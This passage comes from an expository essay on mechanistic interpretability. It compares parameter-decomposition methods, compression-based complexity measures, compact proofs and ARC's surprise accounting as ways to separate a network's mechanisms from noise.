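The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the component, and the second is α bits for each rank-one piece. Training can't minimise the number of active components or their rank directly, because neither changes smoothly, so it uses the losses as proxies.

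This code also determines when two pieces should be one component. Suppose there are 1,024 components and α is 8. When two rank-one pieces are both active, they take 36 bits as separate components and 26 bits as one. When only one is active, it takes 18 bits as a separate component, but the merged component still takes 26. Merging therefore shortens the description if both pieces are active on more than four inputs for every five on which only one is active. If α is zero, everything merges back into the original network, and if α is very large, every piece stays separate.

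The formula is closer to a measure of how much of the explanation someone has to read to understand one input. It isn't a two-part code for the weights, because it leaves out the components themselves, much as the first description-length score for SAEs left out the dictionary, and its faithfulness loss isn't in bits. A receiver with all the components could also add them up and run the network without being told which were active.

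### Tests with known answers

Braun and colleagues tried APD on small networks whose mechanisms they could identify in advance. One of these networks represents features in fewer dimensions than there are features. Each column of its weight matrix holds the direction of one feature, so a correct decomposition has one component per column. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the components had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the columns but were about 6.5% too short. With five features in two dimensions, the similarity was 0.998 and the components were about 11% too short.

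Another network had to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, though some components also contained part of a second one. Switching off a random half of the components usually changed the output little if the ones for the active inputs stayed on, but the error rose sharply if those were switched off. Spreading the neurons over two layers gave similar results with more mixed components. On a network the researchers had built by hand, APD's training was so sensitive to its settings that they describe the successful run they show as cherry-picked.

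These tests provide little evidence about how APD handles noise in the weights. In the first network, for example, the columns add up to exactly the whole matrix, so there is no unstructured content for APD to deal with.

### From toy networks to a language model

APD is impractical for larger networks because every component is as big as the network itself. It also requires a rough estimate of how many components should be active, and its estimates of their influence can be wrong. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which researchers can group into larger components. For each input, a small trained function gives every subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1,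 and trains the resulting network to match the original network's output. A penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

The random multipliers make the test stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both would seem unnecessary if the test only removed them together. SPD also shrinks them by different amounts, which changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's main toy networks and in two harder ones where APD struggled, without making the components too short.

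The interpretability company Goodfire published the next version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), in May 2026. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, decomposing 24 matrices that contain about 28 million of those parameters. Some of the matrices belong to attention, which moves information between tokens, and the rest belong to the MLPs, which process each token separately.

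VPD adds a search for the most damaging combination of multipliers, because random ones can miss serious problems. Suppose 10,000 supposedly unimportant parts each change an output by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards, so that together they cancel. Shrinking them at random typically changes the output by about 0.3, but keeping only the upward ones changes it by 50.

The other main addition is a penalty on subcomponents that are important on many inputs. Without it, one rank-one matrix can combine unrelated mechanisms that are never needed at the same time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* justifies the penalty partly by the precision each subcomponent needs. A rounding error in a subcomponent does damage on every input that uses it, so a frequently used subcomponent must be specified more precisely. If the damage grows with the square of the error, each number needs ½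 log₂ *n* bits plus a constant, where *n* is the number of uses. MDL assigns the same number of bits to a parameter estimated from *n* samples. A subcomponent used on a million tokens would need about 6.6 more bits per number than one used on a hundred. But the researchers say they chose the penalty largely by trial and error.

Of VPD's 38,912 subcomponents, only 9,972 had an average importance above one in a million, and about 205 were important at any one token. The next table shows how well the network predicts text when only part of the decomposition remains. The last column gives the share of the original training run that the network needed to reach the same loss.

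| What remains | Loss (nats per token) | Training matched |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The search for damaging combinations gave worse results. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gave a divergence of 67. Some combinations of the subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant can therefore change the output drastically.

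One example shows why this matters for short explanations. Given "The princess lost", the network predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six subcomponents, at particular tokens, raises that to 0.895. But when the search can also restore parts of the other subcomponents, the probability falls below 0.0005. A set of 150, chosen to withstand the search, still gives 0.443. The six are enough to produce the answer, but they omit most of what keeps the network from giving a different answer.

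### Where does the noise go?

Decomposition handles interference well in the toy network of five features in two dimensions. When only one feature is active, the full network also produces weaker signals for features with overlapping directions, and a threshold then removes these signals. The active feature's component produces no such signals by itself, since the interference appears only when several components act together.

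In practice, some of it can still end up in the components. Braun and colleagues suspect that this made their components too short. The target network's outputs contained interference, and each component may have learned small amounts of other features' mechanisms to reproduce it.

Weights that the network never uses are a different problem, because the parts must add up to the original weights. APD has no separate place for them, so they must go into some component or remain as an error in the sum. VPD assigns whatever the subcomponents of each matrix don't account for to a remainder. The remainder always has an importance of zero, and training also pushes it to be small. At the end of training, its average squared value was 0.0000024 per weight, and leaving it out raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72.

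The weights can contain a lot of noise even when the remainder is small. VPD penalises a subcomponent for being important but not for being large, so a subcomponent that is never important can hold any amount of unstructured weight without penalty. In the second layer, for example, one 768 × 768 attention matrix had only 15 of its 512 subcomponents in regular use. Those 15 can cover at most 15 of the 768 dimensions. Any content outside those dimensions must be in the other 497 subcomponents or the remainder.

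The unused part is the closest thing to a noise term in VPD, but it may not be pure noise. Keeping only the important subcomponents at each token raises the loss by 0.23 nats. Either the discarded parts carry some useful information or VPD wrongly marked some subcomponents as unimportant.

A component that holds leftovers can also hide a false explanation. Braun and colleagues describe components that are each trained separately to give the right outputs on some task, but have nothing to do with the network's real mechanisms. One last component can hold whatever is needed to make the sum correct. In the extreme case, each training input has its own invented component, which amounts to a lookup table. The decomposition then looks faithful and uses only one component at a time. Testing other combinations exposes the false explanation, because the invented components interfere when several are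 partly switched on.

But a test that allows every combination is too strict. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that the search can exploit random interference in parts of the network that are practically inactive, as in the example with 10,000 small effects. Requiring complete resistance to the search would rule out short descriptions that are right in almost every case. The paper doesn't give a general answer for how much resistance is enough, but suggests basing the level on the removals researchers are likely to make. As with time-bounded definitions of structure, whether something counts as noise depends partly on how hard we look for its effects.

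### Is a component an accident of training?

Removing a subcomponent shows whether the network uses it, but accidental features of the weights can also affect the output. VPD measures success by how closely it matches the original network's output, not by how well it predicts text. A subcomponent that only made predictions worse, like the direct connection from "IN" to "utions", could therefore count as important.

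The strongest check on VPD itself is that the number of subcomponents it uses barely changes when it is given more. As the number available varied eightfold, between about 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. In comparable methods that decompose activations, the number of active features grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also describes five runs of VPD from different random seeds. But all of these runs decompose the same trained network, so an accident of its training would be present in every run.

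Evidence about what a subcomponent does is more helpful. Several subcomponents in one matrix are active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". The researchers changed the output of one of them so that the network would complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o", and the edit worked with limited side effects. Emoticons are a real pattern in text, so this subcomponent is hard to dismiss as an accident. But the researchers say they picked this case because it looked easy, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better result.

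A more general test would be to remove each subcomponent and measure the loss on new text, instead of the distance from the original output. If the loss doesn't rise, the subcomponent isn't helping with that text. Researchers could also train a second network from a new seed and look for matching subcomponents, as Olah and colleagues did with individual weights in their toy model.

### Is the explanation shorter than the network?

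An explanation of the weights should at least be shorter than the weights. We can check this roughly for VPD by counting the numbers in its subcomponents. An attention subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers and an MLP subcomponent takes 3,840. The second layer has 386 attention subcomponents and 462 MLP subcomponents in regular use. Together they take 2.4 million numbers, so the explanation is about a third as long as the layer's 7.1 million weights.

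The other layers use many more subcomponents. Across all four layers, the decomposition contains between 19 and 37 million numbers, depending on how many subcomponents of each kind are in use. The original matrices contain 28 million, so the decomposition may be no shorter than what it explains.

This count doesn't include a rule for deciding which subcomponents matter on a given input. VPD uses another transformer for that, with 27,648 inputs, 38,912 outputs and internal vectors of 2,048 numbers. The matrices that map into and out of these vectors would contain about 136 million numbers, twice as many as the network under study. We could instead list the important subcomponents for each token, but specifying 205 out of 9,972 takes about 1,440 bits per token. After about 160,000 tokens, the lists would take more bits than all the decomposed weights stored at 8 bits each.

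A simpler rule might work. In SPD's toy networks, a tiny function predicted each subcomponent's importance from how strongly that subcomponent responded to the input. People can also learn something from individual subcomponents without a complete description of the network. But using few subcomponents at a time doesn't by itself show that VPD has compressed the network.

The original weights are also too easy a baseline to beat, since most networks can be compressed. An explanation that is shorter than the raw weights but longer than a compressed copy doesn't capture any structure beyond what the compressor already uses. We therefore need to know how far the weights can be compressed without changing what the network can do.

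### Complexity during grokking

Grokking is a good test for such a measure. A network that groks fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later. Suppose it learns addition modulo 113 from 30% of the addition table. Memorising those 3,831 answers takes about 26,000 bits, while the rule for computing them is far shorter. A measure of structure should therefore fall when the network switches from memorising answers to using the rule.

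DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues found this pattern in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), using small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. They made the weights as coarse as possible without raising the loss beyond a set tolerance, then compressed the result with an ordinary file compressor. The compressed size rose while the networks memorised their training examples and fell as they began to generalise. Coarsening is essential because exact weights contain many random-looking digits that have almost no effect but that a compressor can't shorten. The compressed size is an upper bound on the complexity of the coarsened network, which performs about as well as the original.

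Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, used a different estimate on networks with up to a billion parameters. They round each weight to a whole number, typically of 8 bits, and make a separate grid for each binary digit. They cut each grid into 4 × 4 blocks and look up each block's complexity in a table. The table comes from running huge numbers of very small programs, and a block counts as simple if many of them print it. Repeats of a block add only the logarithm of the number of copies.

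By this estimate, complexity fell as networks learned, rose when they overfitted, and followed the delayed generalisation in grokking. It was also lower in 100 pretrained models than in random weights, with the reduction concentrated in the most significant digits. This fits the idea that the last digits of a weight are mostly noise.

The two methods can disagree about the start of training. The first digits of an untrained network's weights are already random, so the method of Bakhtiarifard and colleagues gives the network a high complexity. DeMoss and colleagues allow any change that leaves the loss about the same, and an untrained network has little performance to lose, which is probably why their measure starts low and rises. Their method is better suited to scoring explanations because it doesn't count random digits that don't affect performance.

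The block estimate also can't serve as a code length for large networks. It records how often each block occurs but not where, so nobody could rebuild the weights from it. There are only 65,536 possible 4 × 4 blocks, and a network with 100 million weights has more than six million blocks per digit. Nearly every possible block could therefore occur, leaving the estimate little room to vary. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues recognise that the estimate can saturate like this. Their results are better evidence about whether complexity rises or falls than about how many bits of structure a network contains.

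### How precisely do the weights need to be stated?

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different parameters can give the same behaviour, can be used to calculate how many digits matter. *Interpreting Complexity* explains its main quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, which describes the region of settings close to the trained weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. A small λ means many nearby settings work almost equally well.

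We can turn this into bits in the same way as for any other choice. Picking out a region that fills a fraction V of the available space takes −log₂ V bits, which here is about λ log₂(1/ε). If we allow an extra loss of about 1/N per sample, the weights take

λ log₂ N bits

plus smaller terms. In an ordinary statistical model with *k* parameters, the loss rises with the square of the error in each one, λ is *k*/2, and we get the usual MDL formula. In a neural network, λ can be much smaller. A parameter whose error raises the loss only through its fourth power adds 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2, and one with no effect adds nothing. With a million samples, the three kinds of parameter take about 10, 5 and 0 bits.

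Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) developed this link between MDL and singular learning theory in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They compressed Pythia models by several methods, including quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. The estimated λ was closely related, in some cases linearly, to how far a model could be compressed. This supports λ as a measure of how much precision a network needs. But estimating λ requires sampling many settings near the trained weights, so the result is uncertain.

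A network's behaviour can depend on precise weights without coming from a general mechanism. In *Interpreting Complexity*, a small network was trained to classify handwritten digits, with wrong labels on 10% of the training images, until it reproduced nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. The researchers then made many small random changes to the weights and tracked the loss on each image. The loss rose much more for the mislabelled images, and a simple classifier could identify them from the pattern of the rise with over 95% accuracy. In a network trained only on correct labels, the images most sensitive to such changes were mostly misshapen or ambiguous. Memorised accidents can therefore take more bits to state than the general rule, and counting all those bits as structure would reward memorisation.

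The number of bits we count depends on what the compressed network has to preserve. If it must reproduce the original outputs, as in parameter decomposition, we have to keep harmful interference and memorised labels, but we can round much of this away if it only has to predict new data as well as the original does. A fair test of an explanation would compare its length with that of a compressed network that meets the same requirement.

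## Can the unexplained part of a network be shown to be noise?

Even an explanation shorter than a compressed copy of the network leaves some of the network unexplained. Researchers can try to prove that this residual does no harm, replace it with random values to see whether anything changes, or presume it has no structure until someone finds some. They have tried all three on the same kind of small transformer, with widely different results.

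### Proving that the residual is harmless

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers from different random seeds to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs. The researchers then used 102 strategies to look for short proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some stated value.

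Each proof is mostly a calculation on the weights, so its length is counted in arithmetic operations. The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. At the other extreme, we can prove without any calculation that the accuracy is at least zero. A useful proof between these extremes has to use some knowledge of the mechanism.

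The network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into its output. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, so if the two largest numbers are 40 and 37, the 40 gets about 40 times as much attention as the 37. The "cubic" proof uses part of this knowledge to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers, because a network that is right on the relevant simple sequences must also be right on more varied ones made from the same numbers. Shorter proofs check two numbers at a time, and some also replace parts of the weights with simple approximations.

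| Proof | Operations | Average bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Check up to three distinct numbers (cubic) | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 |
| Check two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Also approximate the attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.610 |
| Use the cheapest error limits for both | 2²¹ | 0.283 |

The direct path is the last number's influence on the output that doesn't pass through attention. The last three proofs take about the same number of operations here, partly because all three still multiply out the matrices for the copying step. In larger networks, the last proof would save more operations on the other two steps.

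Gross and colleagues also counted how many free numbers each proof leaves to be measured. The proof that runs every input leaves 2³⁰, one for each of the 64 possible answers to each input. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, and the shorter ones leave 2¹² or 2¹³. The proofs that use more of the mechanism are shorter and leave less unexplained, but they give weaker guarantees.

### Why small errors become large

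The guarantees weaken because a proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes the worst possible values. This can matter a lot in the attention step, which we can write as a 64 × 64 table of scores, one for each pairing of the last number with a number it might attend to. In the network that the researchers studied most closely, one pattern dominates the table: the score rises steadily with the size of the number attended to. This pattern has a singular value of about 7,440, and the next largest is under 15, so the rest of the table seems negligible.

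However, the table is the product of four smaller matrices, and a short proof has to avoid multiplying them out. It separates each matrix into its main patterns and a leftover part, then bounds how much the product of the leftovers could change the difference between two scores in the same row. The largest change they can actually cause is just under 1.85. The main pattern adds about 7 to the score for each step in size, so this change is about a quarter of the effect of one step. The methods in the next table that take less computation can prove only much weaker bounds.

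| Method | Limit on the difference | Equivalent steps in size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the leftover matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Use the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Combine limits on the rows of each matrix | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector. When we multiply the four values, we assume that each matrix stretches its input as much as possible and that the result points in the direction the next matrix stretches most. Four unrelated matrices would almost never line up like this, but to rule it out we need to know how their directions are related. The obvious way to find out is to multiply the matrices, which we wanted to avoid. If we overestimate the stretch by a factor of three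 at each of the four steps, the final limit is 81 times too high.

The method with a limit of 97 is the one whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights. With that limit, a proof can't rule out that a number 13 below the largest gets more attention than the largest. All the smaller numbers are at least 14 below the largest in only about 40% of sequences, which helps explain why the proof that takes the least computation guarantees so little.

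The bounds can still help to grade how faithful an explanation is. Among proofs that treat the attention table as a single pattern, the bound was tighter for networks whose tables came closer to having a single pattern. In the clearest case, this closeness accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound between networks. But a loose bound doesn't show that the residual has structure, since the residuals here were tiny, and a tight bound shows only that the residual can't do much harm to this behaviour, not that it is noise.

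Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless noise" and speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why random errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, a better understanding of the mechanism won't always lead to a better short proof.

### Replacing the residual with random values

If the residual is structureless noise, the network should perform just as well with other noise of the same kind in its place. We can test this by replacing the residual and running the network again.

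Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies this idea to activations. Researchers first state which parts of the network matter for a behaviour and what information each part carries. They then replace each part's activation with its activation on a different input, chosen so that the change shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. If the explanation treats a part as irrelevant, they can use any input.

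Suppose we claim that the attention step in the transformers above passes on only the largest number. We could then replace the step's output for the input 5, 40, 12, 7 with its output for 40, 3, 31, 22, and the network should still answer 40 because both inputs have the same largest number. If such replacements often change the answer, the step carries information that we missed or described wrongly. Using the network's own activations as replacements keeps their usual size and the usual relations between them, which independent random numbers would destroy.

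Gross and colleagues took the four leftover matrices, whose entries roughly follow a bell curve, and replaced the entries with random ones. In 100 trials, the largest difference between consecutive scores averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13, whether they reused the real entries or drew new ones from a bell curve. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher. We can't work out the exact probability of such a result from 100 trials, but it would be rare for truly random matrices.

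The residual therefore has some structure, even though its entries looked random. Its errors are larger when the input numbers are larger. The researchers suspect the training data causes this. When the largest number is high, the second largest tends to be further below it, so errors do less harm and training does less to remove them. This is a small-scale example of randomness deficiency, because the residual fails a simple test that random matrices usually pass.

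It also shows that the proofs are weak almost entirely because they can't rule out structure that the network doesn't have. The real leftovers have about 1.4 times the effect of random ones, but the method that uses the least compute can only prove that their effect is at most about 74 times that of random ones.

In other networks, the residual may contain more structure. Preliminary tests on transformers that perform modular addition suggest that performance drops steeply when the supposed noise is randomised, much as short proofs lose their guarantees. If these results hold up, there may be few cases where the residual is noise but nobody can prove it, and what looked like noise would often be part of the mechanism.

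Successfully replacing the residual with random values shows only that the residual made little difference to the behaviour we measured on the inputs we tested. The residual may still matter for another behaviour or on rare inputs. The result also depends on how the random values are chosen, because a residual can look typical of one kind of noise but not of another.

We could avoid some of this uncertainty by using the randomised network instead of the original. Randomising would have removed any structure we had mistaken for noise, so if performance remained good, we wouldn't need to know whether the original residual contained structure.

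We could also add noise of a known size to every activation during training and use, so that a mechanism has to produce stronger signals to work. Unexplained effects smaller than the noise would then probably be harmless, but a signal too weak to detect in one neuron could still be detected across many. For example, if 10,000 neurons carry the same signal at a tenth of the strength of the noise, and the noise is independent in each neuron, then the signal in their average is ten times as strong as the remaining noise.

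### Presuming that there is no structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs can work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that a lack of structure is hard to prove even in pure mathematics. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although we have no reason to expect anything else.

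ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which estimate a property of a network by assuming it has no structure except what someone has pointed out. If we know only that two signals are each on half the time, we estimate that they are on together a quarter of the time. If someone then notices that they are copies of each other, we raise the estimate to a half. Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation is always open to revision as we discover more.

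Interpretability researchers already reason like this. When they find a connection from an early curve detector in an image network to a later one, they conclude that the first helps to drive the second, without first proving that no other neuron cancels its effect. ARC also applied the method to the networks that find the largest of four numbers. It roughly followed the cubic proof but estimated the errors instead of assuming the worst case. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

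The danger is that we could presume whatever is convenient. ARC's answer is surprise accounting, which charges an explanation for its own surprise as well as for the surprise it leaves:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

Both parts are measured in bits. The first counts the times something in the explanation happens to work out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be by chance, given the explanation.

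### A circuit that always says TRUE

ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both inputs are TRUE, an OR gate does so if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half that receive the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

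| What we have noticed | Explanation | Behaviour | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves are also related | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates are also related | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss that comes up heads, so 256 of them make 256 bits.

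The final gate could have been an AND or an OR, so specifying that it is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. Each TRUE then carries only log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits, or 106.25 bits for all 256.

Next, we compare the NOT gates in the two halves. In the first layer, exactly one place in each corresponding pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both places have one or neither does. There are 15 such pairs, and each could have matched or differed, so this adds 15 bits.

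The first-layer signals in the two halves are now exact opposites. If we assume the AND and OR gates are random, this opposition halves at each layer, because corresponding gates preserve it when they differ and destroy it when they are the same. The two inputs to the final OR therefore have a correlation of −0.125. The OR outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, which is slightly less likely when they tend to disagree. The chance of TRUE rises from 75% to 78.1%, which lowers the surprise of the behaviour to 91.17 bits.

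Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This holds for all seven pairs, so it adds seven bits to the total. The bottom half is then the negation of the top half, because "not both" means the same as "at least one is not". For any input, one of the halves is TRUE, so the final OR is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

The third explanation adds 15 bits and saves 15.08, so it lowers the total by only 0.08 bits compared with the second. Someone who stopped when the total levelled off might have stopped there, just before a drop of 84 bits. A flat stretch in the total is therefore poor evidence that only noise remains. An antistochastic string's curve can likewise stay high until a sudden drop.

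### When to stop looking

ARC instead suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

ARC built the circuit by choosing the gates in the top half at random, adding a negated copy as the bottom half, and joining them with an OR. Once the top half was fixed, 23 two-way choices had to come out right, which would happen by chance about once in eight million tries. The explanation also has 23 bits of surprise, so it accounts for everything that distinguishes the circuit from a random one. The 107-bit explanations were far above 23 bits, so we would have known to keep looking.

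The rule also explains when we may treat memorisation as a brute fact. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a lookup table is an adequate explanation as long as no other explanation has less total surprise. If the network instead uses a general procedure, an explanation that describes the procedure will have less total surprise than a table that lists every answer.

For a trained network, we would need to know how many bits of optimisation training applied. The number of bits in the weights is an upper limit, but usually a very loose one. The local learning coefficient might give a better estimate, since it reflects how precisely the weights must be set. But some of that optimisation may have gone into memorising chance patterns in the training data, so an explanation that matches the total must also account for those.

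### How surprise accounting differs from MDL

Surprise accounting closely resembles MDL, and ARC notes that the total resembles BIC, but surprise accounting and MDL are used to answer different questions. Applied to the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs, MDL selects the shortest model of those data, which is a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That model describes the behaviour very well, but it doesn't explain why this particular collection of gates always gives TRUE, which a heuristic explanation has to do.

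In surprise accounting, running the circuit on every input would not reduce the total surprise. We would know all the outputs, but each one would be another check that happened to come out TRUE, so the 256 bits would move from the behaviour to the explanation.

The method's weakness is that measuring surprise requires a view of what else could have happened. The example assumes a reference class in which each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each possible NOT gate was equally likely to be present. If 90% of the gates in the reference class were ORs, noticing that the final gate is an OR would take 0.15 bits instead of one.

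For the circuit, one reference class is enough. More complicated explanations may need several, or may rest on judgements that don't correspond to any precise set of probabilities. No settled rule covers these cases, so much of the accounting is still informal or ambiguous. MDL has the same problem with its choice of code, but researchers can write the code down and calculate the length of any message in it.

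### Surprise accounting on trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* collects trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One family reads a sequence of numbers one at a time and must report the position of the second largest. Even among networks this small, the only one researchers have convincingly explained in full has ten parameters.

That network reads two numbers, *x* and *y*, and errs about once in 13,000 inputs. Its answer depends on whether *ax* is larger than *by*, where *a* and *b* are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, it is enough to know which of the two is larger. In the other two, *a* and *b* must be almost equal. We can count the surprise as follows:

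- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of four of them is larger than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of *a* and *b* is larger in each of four regions
- 22 bits for *a* and *b* agreeing to within one part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two regions

The total is about 40 bits. Almost no surprise remains, because the error rate follows from how closely *a* and *b* agree. ARC considers it plausible that training also had to apply about 40 bits of optimisation. In that case, the explanation would be a full understanding.

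The region-by-region method fails on deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially, so the explanation would soon contain more surprise than the number of bits in the weights. For a 32-parameter network that handles three numbers, researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC is less sure about this network, but thinks the researchers more or less fully understand it.

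The next network they studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. They found that some of its 16 hidden neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest excluding one particular position. They also used this idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time. By ordinary standards, this would be strong evidence for a mechanism.

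But they worked out only five of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 are densely connected, and the approximations are less accurate for more complicated neurons. Nobody has turned these findings into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, so we have no total surprise to compare with the optimisation. We therefore can't tell whether the connections left out are noise or the rest of the mechanism.

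A score can easily hide this gap. candle-mi, an open-source interpretability library, includes a surprise-accounting function for these networks. It only counts how often an explanation and the network give the same answer, and adds no bits for the explanation itself. A program that finds the second-largest number would agree with the 432-parameter network about 95% of the time, although it contains no information about the weights.

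### Competing with random sampling

ARC now focuses on a test that should be easier to pass. We can always estimate a network's accuracy by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that an estimate based on the network's structure should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same computing time.

If a network outputs 1 on about half of its inputs, we can estimate that fraction from 10,000 random inputs with a typical error of half a percentage point. If we instead estimate it by presuming that the residual has no structure, and we are off by three points, then sampling is more accurate, which shows that we have missed some structure. The test doesn't tell us where that structure is, but it doesn't require a reference class.

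It also treats accidents differently from surprise accounting. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network outputs 1 on 50% of inputs, but the true figure is 49%. The difference may arise because parts of the network reuse the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. This is structure that the explanation should include. Alternatively, only the first ten binary digits of the input may matter, and the network may happen to output 1 for slightly fewer than half of the 1,024 combinations. The explanation should then include the fact that only ten digits matter, but not a reason for the missing 1%. The estimator can find that 1% by running all 1,024 cases. If it has time for only 512, it can treat the rest as evenly split.

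In this scheme, noise is therefore whatever we have to compute because it has no shorter reason. The explanation leaves out such accidents, even though they affect the result.

To rule out methods that rely on sampling indirectly, ARC requires the estimate to be mechanistic, meaning that it follows from the network's structure and not from examples. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and we then run 100 inputs that all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1, whereas a mechanistic method would change the estimate only for those 100 inputs, because nothing in the network's structure suggests that the others are similar. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so whether an estimate qualifies is still a matter of judgement.

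An explanation could also score well merely by stating the correct average. To prevent this, the same explanation must help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, and it must not be much longer than the network's parameters.

Most of the success so far has been with random networks, where it is easiest to presume a lack of structure because training hasn't added any. In 2025, ARC reported an estimator that matched sampling in experiments on random networks with several layers, and a sketch of a proof that it always would. ARC had made progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained, but had not solved that case. It says that matching sampling on the 432-parameter network would be a major breakthrough.

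Researchers hope these methods will eventually do much better than sampling on rare events. If a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a chance of one in a million, we can estimate its probability as 10⁻¹⁸ from a few million samples of the separate failures. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ samples. But a wrong presumption also does the most damage on rare events. If the three failures always happen together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Comparing the estimate with sampling is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because a disaster that rare will hardly ever appear in the sample.

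Networks trained on real data also store some information that is neither mechanism nor noise. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the network explains why the two names go together. An explanation has to take some such facts as given, but if it could take any fact as given, it could assume "this network always behaves well" and explain nothing. One response is to prefer the simplest facts from which the network's behaviour follows. This favours the link between two names, which is simple, over a general claim about how a network behaves, which may be as complicated as the network itself.

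### Showing that small details stay small

Another approach is to show that details lose influence as the description gets coarser. Physicists do this with renormalisation. They average over the finest details of a system, work out how the remaining quantities interact, and repeat. Some details gain influence with each step and others lose it, which is why we can describe how water flows without following every molecule.

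Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose applying this to neural networks. They want to find conditions, which they call separation of scales, under which we can safely ignore fine detail at a chosen level of description. If each step halved the influence of the discarded part, ten steps would reduce it about a thousandfold. In the proofs for the small transformers, by contrast, the errors grew with every matrix. A bound of this kind would assume neither that errors combine in the worst possible way nor that they have no structure.

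The proposal is a research agenda and doesn't yet provide such a bound. Physicists usually use distance or energy to determine which details count as fine-grained. Greenspan and colleagues list several candidate measures for networks, including the length of text a feature depends on and how strongly activations vary along a direction, but they leave open which of these, or what combination, is right.

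## Is the shortest explanation the true mechanism?

Most of the methods described so far prefer the shorter of two explanations that fit a network equally well. This makes sense only if the shorter explanation is more likely to describe the mechanism. There are three main objections: a short description of a network's behaviour may leave out how the network produces it, the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and many explanations can be equally short and faithful.

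### A simple function computed in a roundabout way

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a tiny network with one input *x*, three hidden units and one output. The first two units both compute ReLU(x), which is *x* if *x* is positive and zero otherwise. The third unit copies *x*, and the output combines all three:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x = x

The shortest description of the network's behaviour is "it copies its input". This is correct for every input, but it omits two active units whose effects cancel out.

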